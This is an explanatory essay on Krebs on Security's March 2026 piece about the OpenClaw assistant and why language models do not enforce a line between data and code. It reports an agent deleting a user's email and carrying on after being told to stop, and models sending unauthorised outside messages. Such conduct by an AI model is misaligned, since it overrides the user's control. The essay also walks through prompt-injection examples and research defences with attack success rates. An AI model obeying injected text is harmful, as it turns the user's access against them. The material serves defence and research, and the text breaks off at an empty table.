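# KrebsOnSecurity on OpenClaw and the line between data and code

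## The article of 8 March 2026 and the assistant it describes

Brian Krebs is an American journalist who covered computer crime for *The Washington Post* until the end of 2009 and has since covered it on his own news site. On that site, Krebs on Security (2026), he published *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* on 8 March. The article is about AI assistants, or agents, which are programs that let a language model read a person's files and online accounts and act on them. A language model is software, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text and produces more text in reply. Krebs writes that these assistants are changing what organisations have to worry about, while "blurring the lines between data and code". Data here means content that a computer system should read, store or pass on, such as an email. Code is content that the system carries out, such as a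 program. Much of computer security consists of making sure that a system never carries out data as though it were code. If assistants do blur that line, the problem extends well beyond OpenClaw, the assistant Krebs discusses most.

### What Krebs reports

The sentence about data and code also mentions two other blurred lines, one between a trusted co-worker and an insider threat and the other between an expert hacker and a beginner. Much of the article is about these two lines.

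Krebs starts with OpenClaw, repeating some of the testimonials that the security firm Snyk called remarkable. He then turns to Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, whose OpenClaw began mass-deleting her email in late February and carried on when she told it to stop. He also describes the work of Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester who found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and showed how easily a malicious add-on could spread through the project's public repository. A section headed "When AI Installs AI" covers an attack on Cline, a coding assistant, that put OpenClaw on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

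The article then describes Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had an agent write all the code, and in under a week the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents. Krebs next covers how attackers can use AI. Amazon had described a Russian-speaking attacker of modest skill who used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries. Researchers at Orca Security warned that an intruder inside a company's network could steer the company's AI assistants by planting text where they would read it.

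The closing section introduces the "lethal trifecta", programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb about which kinds of access together let an attacker steal private data. It also covers Claude Code Security, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that scans software for flaws, and the roughly $15 billion in market value that security companies lost in the day after its announcement. The article ends with O'Reilly's view that people will adopt these assistants whatever the risks, and that the open question is whether defenders can adapt in time.

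Data and code come up again only in that closing section, where Krebs reports the view of James Wilson, enterprise technology editor of the security news show Risky Business. Wilson regards the "gradual dissolution of the traditional boundaries between data and code", in Krebs's paraphrase, as one of the more troubling aspects of the AI era. Quoted directly, Wilson says he is "not comfortable using these agents" without first isolating them, and suspects that many people simply install OpenClaw on their laptops and let it run. Isolation here means running the assistant inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer, walled off from the real one), on a separate network, with strict rules about what traffic may pass. This is sensible advice, but it only limits what a misled assistant can reach. It doesn't stop the assistant from being misled or restore the boundary between data and code.

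Krebs asserts the claim in his own voice, reports that a practitioner shares it, and illustrates it with incidents. He gives no technical argument for it and does not explain why a language model would confuse data with code, or what ordinary software has that a language model lacks. Nobody should expect that of a news survey, but it leaves the incidents as the only evidence, and not all of them involve problems specific to language models. People were leaving control panels open to the internet, for instance, long before language models existed.

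### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had spent 13 years building a software company, began OpenClaw as a "playground project", as he later described it on his blog, steipete. Krebs dates its release to November 2025. That is right for the code, but the program then had a different name and did much less. Willison (2026) traced the names through the project's version history and found that it started on 24 November as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. It became CLAWDIS on 3 December, and by 19 December its developers were describing it as a personal AI assistant. In January it was called Clawdbot, until Anthropic, whose model is called Claude, made a trademark complaint. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later, a little over five weeks before Krebs wrote about it.

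The program runs on the user's own machine, often a small computer left on for the purpose. The user chooses a separate language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and OpenClaw sends text to that model and acts on the replies. For most people, the program and its files therefore stay on their own machine, but the text it handles goes to the company that operates the model. Some users run a smaller model on their own hardware instead. People talk to their assistant through messaging apps they already use, such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Discord, Slack and Teams. The assistant keeps a lasting memory of past conversations and the user's preferences.

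What OpenClaw can do depends on what the user connects to it. Krebs notes that it is most useful with complete access to a person's inbox, calendar, files, browser and chat. Willison asked his own copy to list its tools, and the list included reading, writing and editing files, searching the web, controlling a browser, and running shell commands, which are typed orders to the operating system. A program that can run shell commands can do most of what the user could do at the keyboard.

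More established assistants have similar powers but more safeguards. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compares OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which asks for the user's approval before it sends an email and refuses to make bank transfers. OpenClaw has no compulsory approval step. Once the user has set goals and permissions, it can pursue those goals without asking again. Researchers at Trend Micro, which sells security products, concluded that OpenClaw amplifies risks that every such assistant has, because its users can grant it any permission they like, but that it introduces no new category of risk.

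Krebs also stresses that OpenClaw acts without waiting for a command. It does this with a timer. By default, according to OpenClaw's documentation as of April 2026, the program sends the model a standing message every 30 minutes, or every hour for users who sign in to Anthropic's models in certain ways. The message is an instruction to read a checklist file, if there is one, and follow it strictly. A typical checklist item is to scan the inbox for anything urgent or to check for upcoming meetings that need preparation. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which the program discards. If the checklist file does not exist, the program still sends the message, and the outcome depends on the model.

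"Without being prompted" means that no person prompts the model. OpenClaw still sends it a prompt, in the same form as a message from the user. The checklist is an ordinary text file, which the model can rewrite if the user tells it to.

### How widely people use it

Most of the adoption figures from early 2026 count stars on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. A star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add with one click. Willison put the number at 196,000 on 15 February, by which time some 600 people had contributed to the code. The project's page showed 247,000 on 2 March. Later that month the total passed 250,000, and OpenClaw overtook React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. Tianzhou's *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub* reported that this put it first among software projects on the site, excluding pages that merely collect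 links. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says OpenClaw Is To Agentic AI What GPT Was To Chattybots* put the climb at under four months, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* reports a peak of more than two million visitors in a single week. At Nvidia's conference that March, where the company was launching a product built on OpenClaw, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called OpenClaw "the most popular open source project in the history of humanity" (NVIDIA, 2026).

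Stars and visits measure attention, but they do not show how many people kept the program running after the first weekend or what they connected it to. Trend Micro cites a report that one organisation in five had OpenClaw on its systems without the IT department's approval, which is closer to what a security team would want to know. The largest figure comes from OpenClaw's own announcement of its new foundation in mid-2026, which gives a total of 4.5 million new "claws" every week. The announcement does not explain what counts as a claw, so the number is hard to use.

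Steinberger had already left for OpenAI in February, before Krebs's article appeared. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported a promise from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source. Since Krebs wrote, the project has moved to the OpenClaw Foundation and remained open source. The foundation is an American non-profit with a paid staff, and OpenAI is one of its major donors. Steinberger still makes OpenClaw's technical decisions while leading a team inside OpenAI.

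Version 2.0, the work of 933 contributors, followed on 30 August 2026. According to OpenClaw's announcement, that release contains about half of all the code changes the project has ever accepted. The developers simplified installation, rebuilt the browser app and added shared cloud sessions, in which several people can work with the same assistant. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) describes a program that runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. Updates have continued, including OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) in October.

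In February, Willison noted that people were using "claw" for a class of agents like OpenClaw, which generally run on personal hardware, take instructions through messaging apps and can schedule their own tasks. Microsoft has since built a product for businesses on OpenClaw's code. Findings about how OpenClaw handles data and code are likely to matter for these other agents too, because they pass text to a language model in much the same way.

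### From an email to an action

An example from OpenClaw's version 2.0 announcement helps explain the remaining terms. A parent asks the assistant to watch an inbox for emails from the children's school and send a Telegram message when something important comes in, such as homework that is due.

When the timer fires, OpenClaw puts together the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step: the program's standing instructions, the conversation so far, notes from memory, and whatever its tools have returned. The model only produces text, but some of that text may be a tool call, which OpenClaw carries out. Here the first tool call would be a search of the inbox. The model has no direct access to the inbox, so OpenClaw runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the context. The model then produces a second tool call, to send the Telegram message, and OpenClaw carries that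 out as well.

Users can extend the assistant with skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular task. The project's public collection of skills is called ClawHub. OpenClaw acts on the instructions in a skill, so installing one from a stranger is closer to installing a stranger's program, even though the plain-language instructions can make it look like a manual.

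The school's emails come from outside the household, as does nearly everything else in the inbox. Security researchers call such material untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or the assistant's operator could have written. It includes web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations as well as mail, and most of it is harmless. In a prompt injection, untrusted content gets a model to follow an instruction that its user did not give. For example, a stranger might send the parent an email containing a request addressed to the assistant, and the model might respond with the tool call that the request describes. This kind of injection is called "indirect" because the instruction arrives in material that the model was supposed to read. The instruction may not be visible to a person. Trend Micro points out that an attacker can hide it in a document's metadata, the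 descriptive information that a file carries alongside its contents.

Krebs on Security defines prompt injection more loosely, as crafted instructions that "trick the system into disregarding its own security safeguards". That definition is closer to jailbreaking, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules, for example to get advice it has been trained to withhold. The two are easily confused because both use clever wording to make a model do something it should not. In a prompt injection, however, a third party writes the text, and the victim is the user, who may not know that anything has happened.

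An injected instruction also need not break any safeguard. The parent might ask the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an accountant, and the assistant should do so. An email from a stranger might contain the same request with a different address. Following it would take the same kind of tool call, with nothing forbidden or unusual in it, and would be wrong only because of where the request came from. The Cline attack in Krebs's article worked this way, since the planted instruction was to install a software package, which is an everyday job for a coding assistant. A model trained to refuse every dangerous request that a user might think up might still send the invoices to the stranger.

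## What the line between data and code is, and why a language model does not enforce it

An assistant should act on the parent's request to forward the invoices but only read the same request from the stranger. Ordinary software faces this problem constantly, and programmers handle it with a data-code line, an enforced rule that a system never executes anything it received as data.

The same content can be data or code, depending on how it is used. A Python file is data to the editor that displays it and code to the interpreter that runs it. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, illustrates the difference with a story about an actor who slipped a wedding promise into a colleague's copy of the script. The colleague spoke the line on set. The promise presumably isn't binding in real life, because reciting a sentence is different from meaning it, but nobody could tell from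 the words alone which the colleague was doing.

A system that only usually treats data as data doesn't have a line under this definition. To be enforced, the rule has to hold for any content, including content from somebody who knows the rule and is trying to get around it.

### Telephones before and after Signaling System 7

In the 1960s, American telephone exchanges controlled one another with tones sent along the same path as callers' voices, an arrangement engineers call in-band signalling. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, describes how anyone who played a 2,600-hertz control tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls. A phone hacker named John Draper noticed that a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced that tone.

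AT&T sometimes changed its tones, made them more complicated or tried to keep them secret. Each change could stop a particular trick, but the exchanges still accepted commands on the same line that carried voices, so any caller who could work out the new tones could give commands again.

Signaling System 7 (SS7), which became a standard in the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. A caller can still whistle at 2,600 hertz, but the whistle is now only a noise to the person at the other end. The exchange doesn't have to detect the attack, because nothing on the voice channel can be a command.

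However, a separate channel doesn't show who is using it. Enea, a company that sells security products to phone operators, describes attackers who impersonate a node in a remote mobile network. They send the targeted network legitimate signalling messages and collect its customers' data from the replies. Keeping callers off the command channel stopped the whistle, but the network also needs to check who sent each command and whether that sender was allowed to send it.

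### A database query with and without parameters

Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up a customer's phone number by surname. The website sends the database a query in SQL, the usual language for such requests. The simplest way to write the website's program is to paste the surname into the text of the query. For a customer called Smith, the database receives this:

`SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

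The quotation marks show where the surname starts and stops. Then somebody looks up a customer called O'Brien:

`SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The database treats the apostrophe as a closing quotation mark, so it reads the surname as O. It then tries to process the remaining letters as part of the command, fails, and returns an error. Nobody has attacked the database, but one character typed as data has changed the structure of a command. Someone who chose the characters after the apostrophe more carefully could make the database do something the programmer never intended, which is called SQL injection.

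With a parameter, the website sends the command and the surname separately. The command has a placeholder where the surname will go:

`SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command from this text alone, and only then compares the value, O'Brien, with the surnames in its table. The apostrophe is now just a character in a name. If somebody typed a complete SQL command into the search box, the database would look for a customer with that whole command as a surname and find nobody.

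A programmer could instead search the input for apostrophes and double each one, which is how SQL writes an apostrophe inside a value. This works for O'Brien, but it relies on the programmer knowing every character and encoding that the database might treat as special. It is therefore closer to AT&T changing its tones than to moving the signals to a separate channel, as SS7 did.

In both the telephone exchange and the parameterised query, where content arrives determines whether the system can execute it as a command, and the wording of the content has no effect. The designers didn't need a list of attacks, and rewording an attack doesn't weaken the rule. The rule only stops the database and the exchange from executing the content as commands. A parameter can still hold a false surname, and a telephone line can still carry a fraudster's voice to somebody who believes it.

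### Was the line always porous?

A sceptic could reply that computers never had much of a line between data and code. Nearly all of them keep programs and data in the same memory, a design named after the mathematician John von Neumann. A program is a file like any other until somebody runs it. Word documents can contain small programs called macros, and web pages routinely deliver scripts along with the text.

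The history largely supports the sceptic. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) traces it through the buffer overflow. In this attack, a program copies more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold, and the processor may run the data that spills over. Researchers warned of the risk in 1972. StackGuard, a tool that detects some overflows, followed in 1998. In 2003 the chipmaker AMD introduced the no-execute bit, which stops a processor from running anything in memory that the system has marked as data.

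Attackers then got around the no-execute bit by supplying data that made the processor jump between fragments of code already in the program, in an order they chose. The no-execute bit did not stop this because the processor ran only the program's own code, never the attackers' data. According to Pant and colleagues, it took about three decades and several layers of defence to contain the problem, and programmers are still replacing the unsafe code.

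So the line between data and code has often been in the wrong place or had gaps. But software designers could still choose where to draw it and require a specific step before content could run as code. Installing a program is one such step. Word, by default, blocks macros in files from the internet, which it identifies by a label that Windows attached when the file arrived, regardless of how the macro is worded.

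The claim in Krebs on Security therefore holds in a narrower sense than the phrase "blurring the lines" suggests. Assistants put a language model at the centre of a system, and nobody has yet shown how to enforce a line between data and code inside a language model. Computing as a whole never had a clean line for assistants to blur. The attack on the no-execute bit is probably the closest precedent. As in that attack, a stranger's email does not have to run as a program, because it only has to influence the assistant's choice among its own tools.

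### The argument about language models

The case that a language model does not enforce the line rests on three premises:

1. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The operator's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email all go into it.
2. The labels that mark who wrote which part are tokens in the same sequence, and the model learned from examples how to respond to them.
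3. Training uses a finite number of examples, and good behaviour on those does not guarantee good behaviour on every text that a stranger could write.

It follows that nothing guarantees that the model will not act on text marked as data.

A language model processes the user's request and a stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens. A standard model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the word "send" gets the same list whether the user or the stranger wrote it. The model then passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every position with information from earlier positions. When the model produces a tool call, it draws on a mixture of information from both the request and the email.

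Operators mark each stretch of text with role tags, such as one for the user and one for tool output, which look like the quotation marks in SQL. Pant and colleagues object that a stranger can type such tags into an email. That is true of plain-text tags, but a careful developer can reserve special tokens that outside text never produces. Even a genuine tag, however, works only as well as the model has learned to follow it, because no code fixes what the tag does in the way that database code fixes what a placeholder in a query does.

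Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much a genuine role tag affects a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags, so that only the tags varied. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recognise from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a token. They applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The conversation included the model's written reasoning, which has its own role tag.

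With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the reasoning text an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning. Without any tags, the figure was 83%. Ye and colleagues then put the whole conversation inside genuine user tags, which labeled every word as the user's. The reasoning text still scored 85% as the model's reasoning and only 2% as the user's words, so the style of the writing outweighed the tags. These figures come from one conversation, but the researchers found the same dominance of style in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe detected the least confusion about roles and 70% where it detected the most.

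Researchers have tried to turn the argument about the gap between training examples and all possible text into a proof. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that if trusted and untrusted text share one token stream, and only learned computation decides which parts are commands, then some text exists that will pass for a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". The same goes for a second model that checks the first one's input. But a language model normally gives almost every possible output some tiny probability, so we learn little about the danger from knowing only that the probability is non-zero.

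Pant and colleagues go further and set out a theorem. Part of it concerns how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of some text, whether the text was trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. With a TV of 0.9, even a perfect guesser would be wrong 5% of the time. For single tokens, overlap is certain, because instructions and emails use the same words. In the researchers' collections, between 62% and 82% of the tokens in system prompts also appeared in ordinary users' messages, depending on the model's vocabulary. A model also takes in each word's position and surroundings, though, and for representations that include these, the overlap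 is an assumption. The measurements that Pant and colleagues offer for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, show partial separation that peaks in the early layers and then declines. They used a different measure of distance, so the results don't yield an error rate.

The theorem has two bigger problems. First, it is about consistency, which is related to the data-code line but isn't the same. The property it supposedly rules out is that a model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory never change when the same untrusted content is encoded differently. A model that obeyed every stranger's email, however it was phrased, would have that property. Second, the proof concludes that the model fails on a new text because training does not settle what happens on it, which does not follow. In the researchers' own trial, Llama 3.1 8B and another small model refused the harmful request under all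 five attack techniques.

The modest conclusion, that a language model does not enforce the line between data and code, doesn't need the theorem. We know why parameterised queries work even on inputs nobody has tested. For a language model's treatment of role tags, we have only its results on tested inputs, which may be very good but don't amount to enforcement.

### Schneier and the National Cyber Security Centre

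Schneier tells the telephone story because he thinks language models have the same fault. In his essay on Schneier on Security, he says buffer overflows, SQL injection and prompt injection are all cases of one problem, that data and commands share a path. Developers can block any prompt injection they know about, but there are endlessly many, and they cannot block the whole class. Schneier expects piecemeal defences, as with the tones, until a researcher works out how to put data and commands on separate paths.

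He also explains why no equivalent of SS7 was available for language models. A telephone exchange does not depend on what callers say, so engineers could move the commands out of the voice channel without losing anything. People use a language model because what it reads changes what it does. Schneier's statement that models "self-modify based on their input data" is rather loose, since reading an email changes only the model's output and not its parameters. That is enough for his argument, because an assistant acts on the output.

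On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C accepts that the two attacks look alike. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. At first sight, data has become an instruction, just as in SQL injection.

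David C nevertheless calls the comparison dangerous, because it leads people to expect a complete fix. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by preventing the database from ever interpreting input as an instruction. People who think prompt injection is the same flaw will look for a similar fix and may trust a product that claims to provide it. The NCSC thinks no such fix exists and that there may never be one, because inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". The post suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can always manipulate into misusing its authority, and planning for the attacks that succeed.

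Schneier and David C differ about the cause. For Schneier, prompt injection is another case of data and commands sharing a path. David C considers it a more fundamental problem than SQL injection. A database processes instructions and data differently, so a programmer can restore the separation after an attack has broken it, but a language model has no such separation to restore. Their practical conclusions are similar, since both say that the known fix does not carry over to language models. But the NCSC's remark about the next token goes a little too far. Ye and colleagues' probes could distinguish roles when tags and style agreed, and the measurements on Llama 3.1 8B also showed some separation between instructions and users' text. Models do learn to represent a distinction between instructions and data, but it is a matter of degree, and a stranger's choice of words can shift it.

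Even the proper fix works only where programmers apply it correctly. David C writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches. But GRC, which publishes the notes to the podcast *Security Now*, reported in 2026 that attackers were exploiting an SQL injection flaw in Drupal, a system that many governments and universities use for their websites. The flaw was in Drupal's database layer, which other programmers rely on to keep data and commands apart. A developer can find and fix a bug like that, but a model that followed a sentence in a CV has no single faulty line of code to correct.

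### Models built to separate instructions from data

If role labels are weak because they are only more text, the obvious remedy is a label that isn't text. Since 2025, several research groups have built models that use such labels. All of them rely on the surrounding program, which has information about where each piece of text came from even if the model does not.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. Their model uses the normal embedding for a token in an instruction, but rotates it by 90 degrees in a fixed way if the token is in data. "Send" in an email therefore starts out with different numbers from "send" in a request, and a stranger cannot undo the rotation by typing anything. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary instruction-following examples that included no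 attacks.

To test separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. The rotation raised scores by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. The average success rate of prompt injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set, but only from 45% to 36% on another. These tests were single exchanges without tools. When Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) later adapted the method to gpt-oss-20b for agent tasks in *Heads of Security*, the model mostly lost the ability to produce usable tool calls and completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents.

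Two newer designs change how attention works. In a standard model, the weight that one position gives to another depends on a score computed from their contents, regardless of who supplied the text. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) adds a term to the score that depends on the text's source. The application assigns every token to one of four "rings": operator, model, user or untrusted source. When the model's or the user's tokens attend to untrusted ones, the model subtracts a penalty from the score. Since the weight depends exponentially on the score, a penalty of 10 would divide the weight by about 22,000.

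On Llama 3 8B, attacks of the kind used in training succeeded less than 1% of the time, against 32.5% for the unprotected model. Attacks from three other collections almost never worked, and attackers with full access to the model's internals succeeded only about 1.5% of the time. But the penalty applies to everything in the untrusted ring, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it suppresses legitimate content as well. Their training examples avoided this problem by putting only the planted instruction in the untrusted ring and leaving the text around it in the user's ring. In a real email, nothing marks the sentence a stranger planted, so an assistant would have to put the whole email in the untrusted ring, where the model could hardly read it, or in the user's ring, where the protection does not apply.

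Shilov and colleagues use a gentler mechanism. A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads, and each head gets its own gates for trusted and untrusted text. A gate multiplies the attention weight by a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns in training. Heads that help the model follow instructions can therefore give the email little weight while other heads still process it. The gates add only 18,432 numbers to gpt-oss-20b. The researchers trained attacks without access to the model's internals. The most effective one succeeded 97% of the time against the ordinary version and 10% of the time against the gated one.

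A gate of this kind never reaches exactly zero, so it reduces the email's influence on the model's actions but does not eliminate it. Attackers who could see inside the model still succeeded in half of the cases, although they needed about three times as much computing. Shilov and colleagues add that no finite evaluation can establish security, because attackers can adapt once they have seen a defence.

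This research breaks one of the premises. Each token now reaches the model with a label for its origin, which doesn't have to be a token itself and which outsiders can't forge. Pant and colleagues say their impossibility theorem doesn't apply to models with this kind of label, and they name ASIDE as an early instance. But that doesn't guarantee that these models will enforce the line between data and code. In all three designs, the model still learns from examples what to do with the label, and strangers' instructions still get through at a measurable rate.

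A designer could guarantee that untrusted text never influences the model by keeping that text away from it completely, but then the model couldn't summarise an email or answer a question about it. An assistant has to understand an email to be useful, whereas a database can store the name O'Brien without understanding it.

### "Do what my accountant's email asks"

A model that never followed instructions arriving as data would have to refuse some legitimate requests. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Do what my accountant's email asks," and the accountant has asked for last month's invoices and a copy of the lease. The assistant should send them, but a strict rule would forbid it because the email arrived as data. Shilov and colleagues concede that their own design has this limit. They say that some tasks, such as installing a software package, legitimately require following outside instructions,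 and that strict separation suits only content the user wants the assistant to process as data.

The line between data and code holds fairly well when the user fixes the action and the email serves only as a parameter. If the user says "pay the invoice in this email", the email fills in an amount and an account number, just as O'Brien fills in the surname. But "do what my accountant's email asks" lets the email determine the action itself. The SQL equivalent would be a placeholder for the entire command, and a program that accepts one treats its input as code, so the user has in effect run the accountant's email as a program.

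The line therefore cannot depend on the channel alone. An instruction in an email is only something to read until the user tells the model to follow it. Several groups of researchers in 2026 have reframed the problem around what the user authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, and argues that filtering out malicious text without limiting the model's authority addresses only the symptom.

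*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) offers a rule that applies to the accountant's case. Outside information may fill in the details of authority the user has already given, but it cannot create new authority. The accountant's email, unlike anyone else's, can determine which documents the assistant sends, because the user delegated that choice to the accountant. *AgentTracer* (2026) adds that this authorisation does not extend to people the accountant mentions. If the accountant's email says a colleague will send further requests, the assistant has no obligation to follow them.

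This rule also explains why measuring how much outside text influenced an action would be the wrong way to look for attacks. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined 29 legitimate decisions by agents in sensitive tasks. When the user had supplied the necessary detail, the user's words were the main influence in 75% of the relevant cases. When the agent had to look the detail up, that fell to 17%. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect, since an assistant doing what the accountant asks will be influenced mostly by the accountant's words.

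Current models are not good at checking who authorised a request. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that ask for a reply. In each pair, one email claims that somebody has already authorised the assistant to answer, and the other makes no such claim. The researchers gave both to a model that could send email, with a user instruction either to reply or only to summarise. When the user told it to reply, Llama 3.3 70B did so in over 97% of cases. When the user asked only for a summary, it should have sent nothing, but it replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authorisation and 50% of those that did not. A version with extra training to ignore injected instructions did worse, replying to 88% and 85%.

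A model given permission to carry out one request may also carry out another that the user hasn't authorised. In a further test, a colleague's email made two requests. The user had authorised one but not the other, which was to send a message to somebody outside the organisation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of scenarios, its successor GPT-5.4 in 34% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the others. Explicit limits evidently help a great deal, but a user who says "do what my accountant's email asks" hasn't set any.

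A better model would not remove the difficulty entirely. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ask what happens when a true claim and a false one look identical to the agent. Suppose an email says that the head of department has approved a refund, and the agent cannot check. Let *p* be the probability that it pays. If the claim is false, the fraud succeeds with probability *p*. If the claim is true, the agent wrongly withholds the refund with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. Giving the agent a way to check the claim, such as a digital signature or a question to the user, avoids this trade-off. The researchers note that their argument does not establish how often an agent will face claims it cannot check. Such claims may be rare when they involve an accountant whom the user can telephone.

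*SpanGuard* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a working filter based on authorisation. It divides whatever a tool returns into blocks, cutting where the text changes direction abruptly. A small language model then checks each block for instructions to the assistant and judges whether the user's task authorises them. The filter deletes any block that it cannot clear. In AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 mini as the assistant, it reduced the success rate of six standard attacks from 31% to 0.3%, while the share of tasks completed in the absence of attacks fell from 74% to 71%. However, the attacks were not designed to defeat this filter, and the judge is itself a language model reading a stranger's text, so the question of whether such text can mislead a model remains, on a smaller scale.

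Asking who authorised an instruction is better than applying a rule about channels because it gives the right answer about the accountant. It also keeps what was valuable in the old line, since nothing written in an email can give it authority. But it is harder to enforce. A database can identify where a value arrived without interpreting it, whereas somebody has to interpret what a user meant by a permission. If the user says "pay invoices from these three suppliers, up to $500 each", a programmer can turn that into a check that ordinary software carries out. "Do what my accountant's email asks" might or might not include a transfer to a bank account the accountant has never mentioned, and the assistant would have to rely on a language model to decide.

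## How an assistant turns the text it reads into actions

The effect a stranger's email can have depends on how the program around the model collects text for it and on which actions the program lets the model's replies trigger with the user's access.

### One message through OpenClaw

OpenClaw runs in a loop. According to OpenClaw's *Agent Loop*, as it stood in March 2026, a message comes in, the program assembles the context, the model replies, the program runs any tools the reply calls for, and then it saves what happened. Suppose the parent from the earlier example types "Has the school written today?" into Telegram. The inbox also holds an email from a stranger, with a request to forward last month's invoices to the stranger's address.

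The parent's question goes first to the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that keeps connections to messaging apps open and screens incoming messages. According to OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a page dated 10 March, an unknown sender receives a pairing code, and the program ignores the message until the owner approves it. If this check works, a stranger can't influence the assistant by messaging it directly, but it has not always worked. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. Of these, 119 concerned how messages enter OpenClaw, mostly because it identified people by details that a sender could change.

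The pairing check applies only to people who talk to the assistant. The stranger's email doesn't go through it because the email reaches the model later, as a search result. OpenClaw can also start a run automatically when Gmail receives a new message, so the stranger's email can itself start the run.

Next, OpenClaw assembles the context. OpenClaw's *System Prompt* (2026) lists what the context contained in version 2026.3.7. The program begins with its standing instructions, which include the available tools, a short safety reminder and a list of installed skills. It then adds several text files from the workspace, the folder where the assistant keeps its files. These contain the assistant's long-term memory, the checklist for the timer, and descriptions of the assistant's persona and the user. OpenClaw adds them again on every turn, up to 20,000 characters per file.

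Most of this text comes from the developers or the parent, but outsiders can add to it in two places. The first is the list of skills, which gives each skill's name and description in its author's words. Anyone who wrote a skill the parent has installed therefore already has text in the standing instructions. If the model selects a skill as relevant, it opens the full instructions, which OpenClaw treats as trusted. The second place is the memory file, where the model may have written notes after reading something from outside.

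OpenClaw now sends the context to the model. The context doesn't include the stranger's email yet, so the model responds only to the parent's question, unless somebody has planted text earlier. The model produces a tool call to search the inbox. OpenClaw runs the search with the parent's login, and the mail service receives an ordinary request from a program the parent has authorised.

The search returns the day's emails, including the stranger's, and OpenClaw adds them to the context between markers that label them as external and untrusted. Later versions, described in OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, also delete character strings that some models would mistake for the start of a new speaker's turn, so an email can't use them to fake one. The label still works only if the model has learned to heed it, as the previous section explains.

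From this point on, the stranger's text can influence everything the model produces. The model might produce a reply saying that the school has written to the parent about homework. It might also produce a tool call to find the invoices, and then another to forward them. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the program has no basis for distinguishing such calls from ones the user intended, so OpenClaw would carry out both as it did the search. It would add each result to the context and call the model again, until the model produced no more tool calls. In the later version described in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a single run can last 48 hours by default before the program ends it.

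OpenClaw forwards an email with a fairly narrow tool, but a shell command gives it access to much more of the parent's computer, unless the parent has set it up to run commands somewhere else.

### Which protections were on by default

In March 2026, OpenClaw had many protections but shipped with only some switched on. The table compares the page of 10 March with later documentation, mainly OpenClaw's *Security*, *The trust boundary* and *Tool and agent permissions*. A sandbox here is a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks a tool can reach.

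| Protection | Default on 10 March 2026 | Default in later documentation |
|---|---|---|
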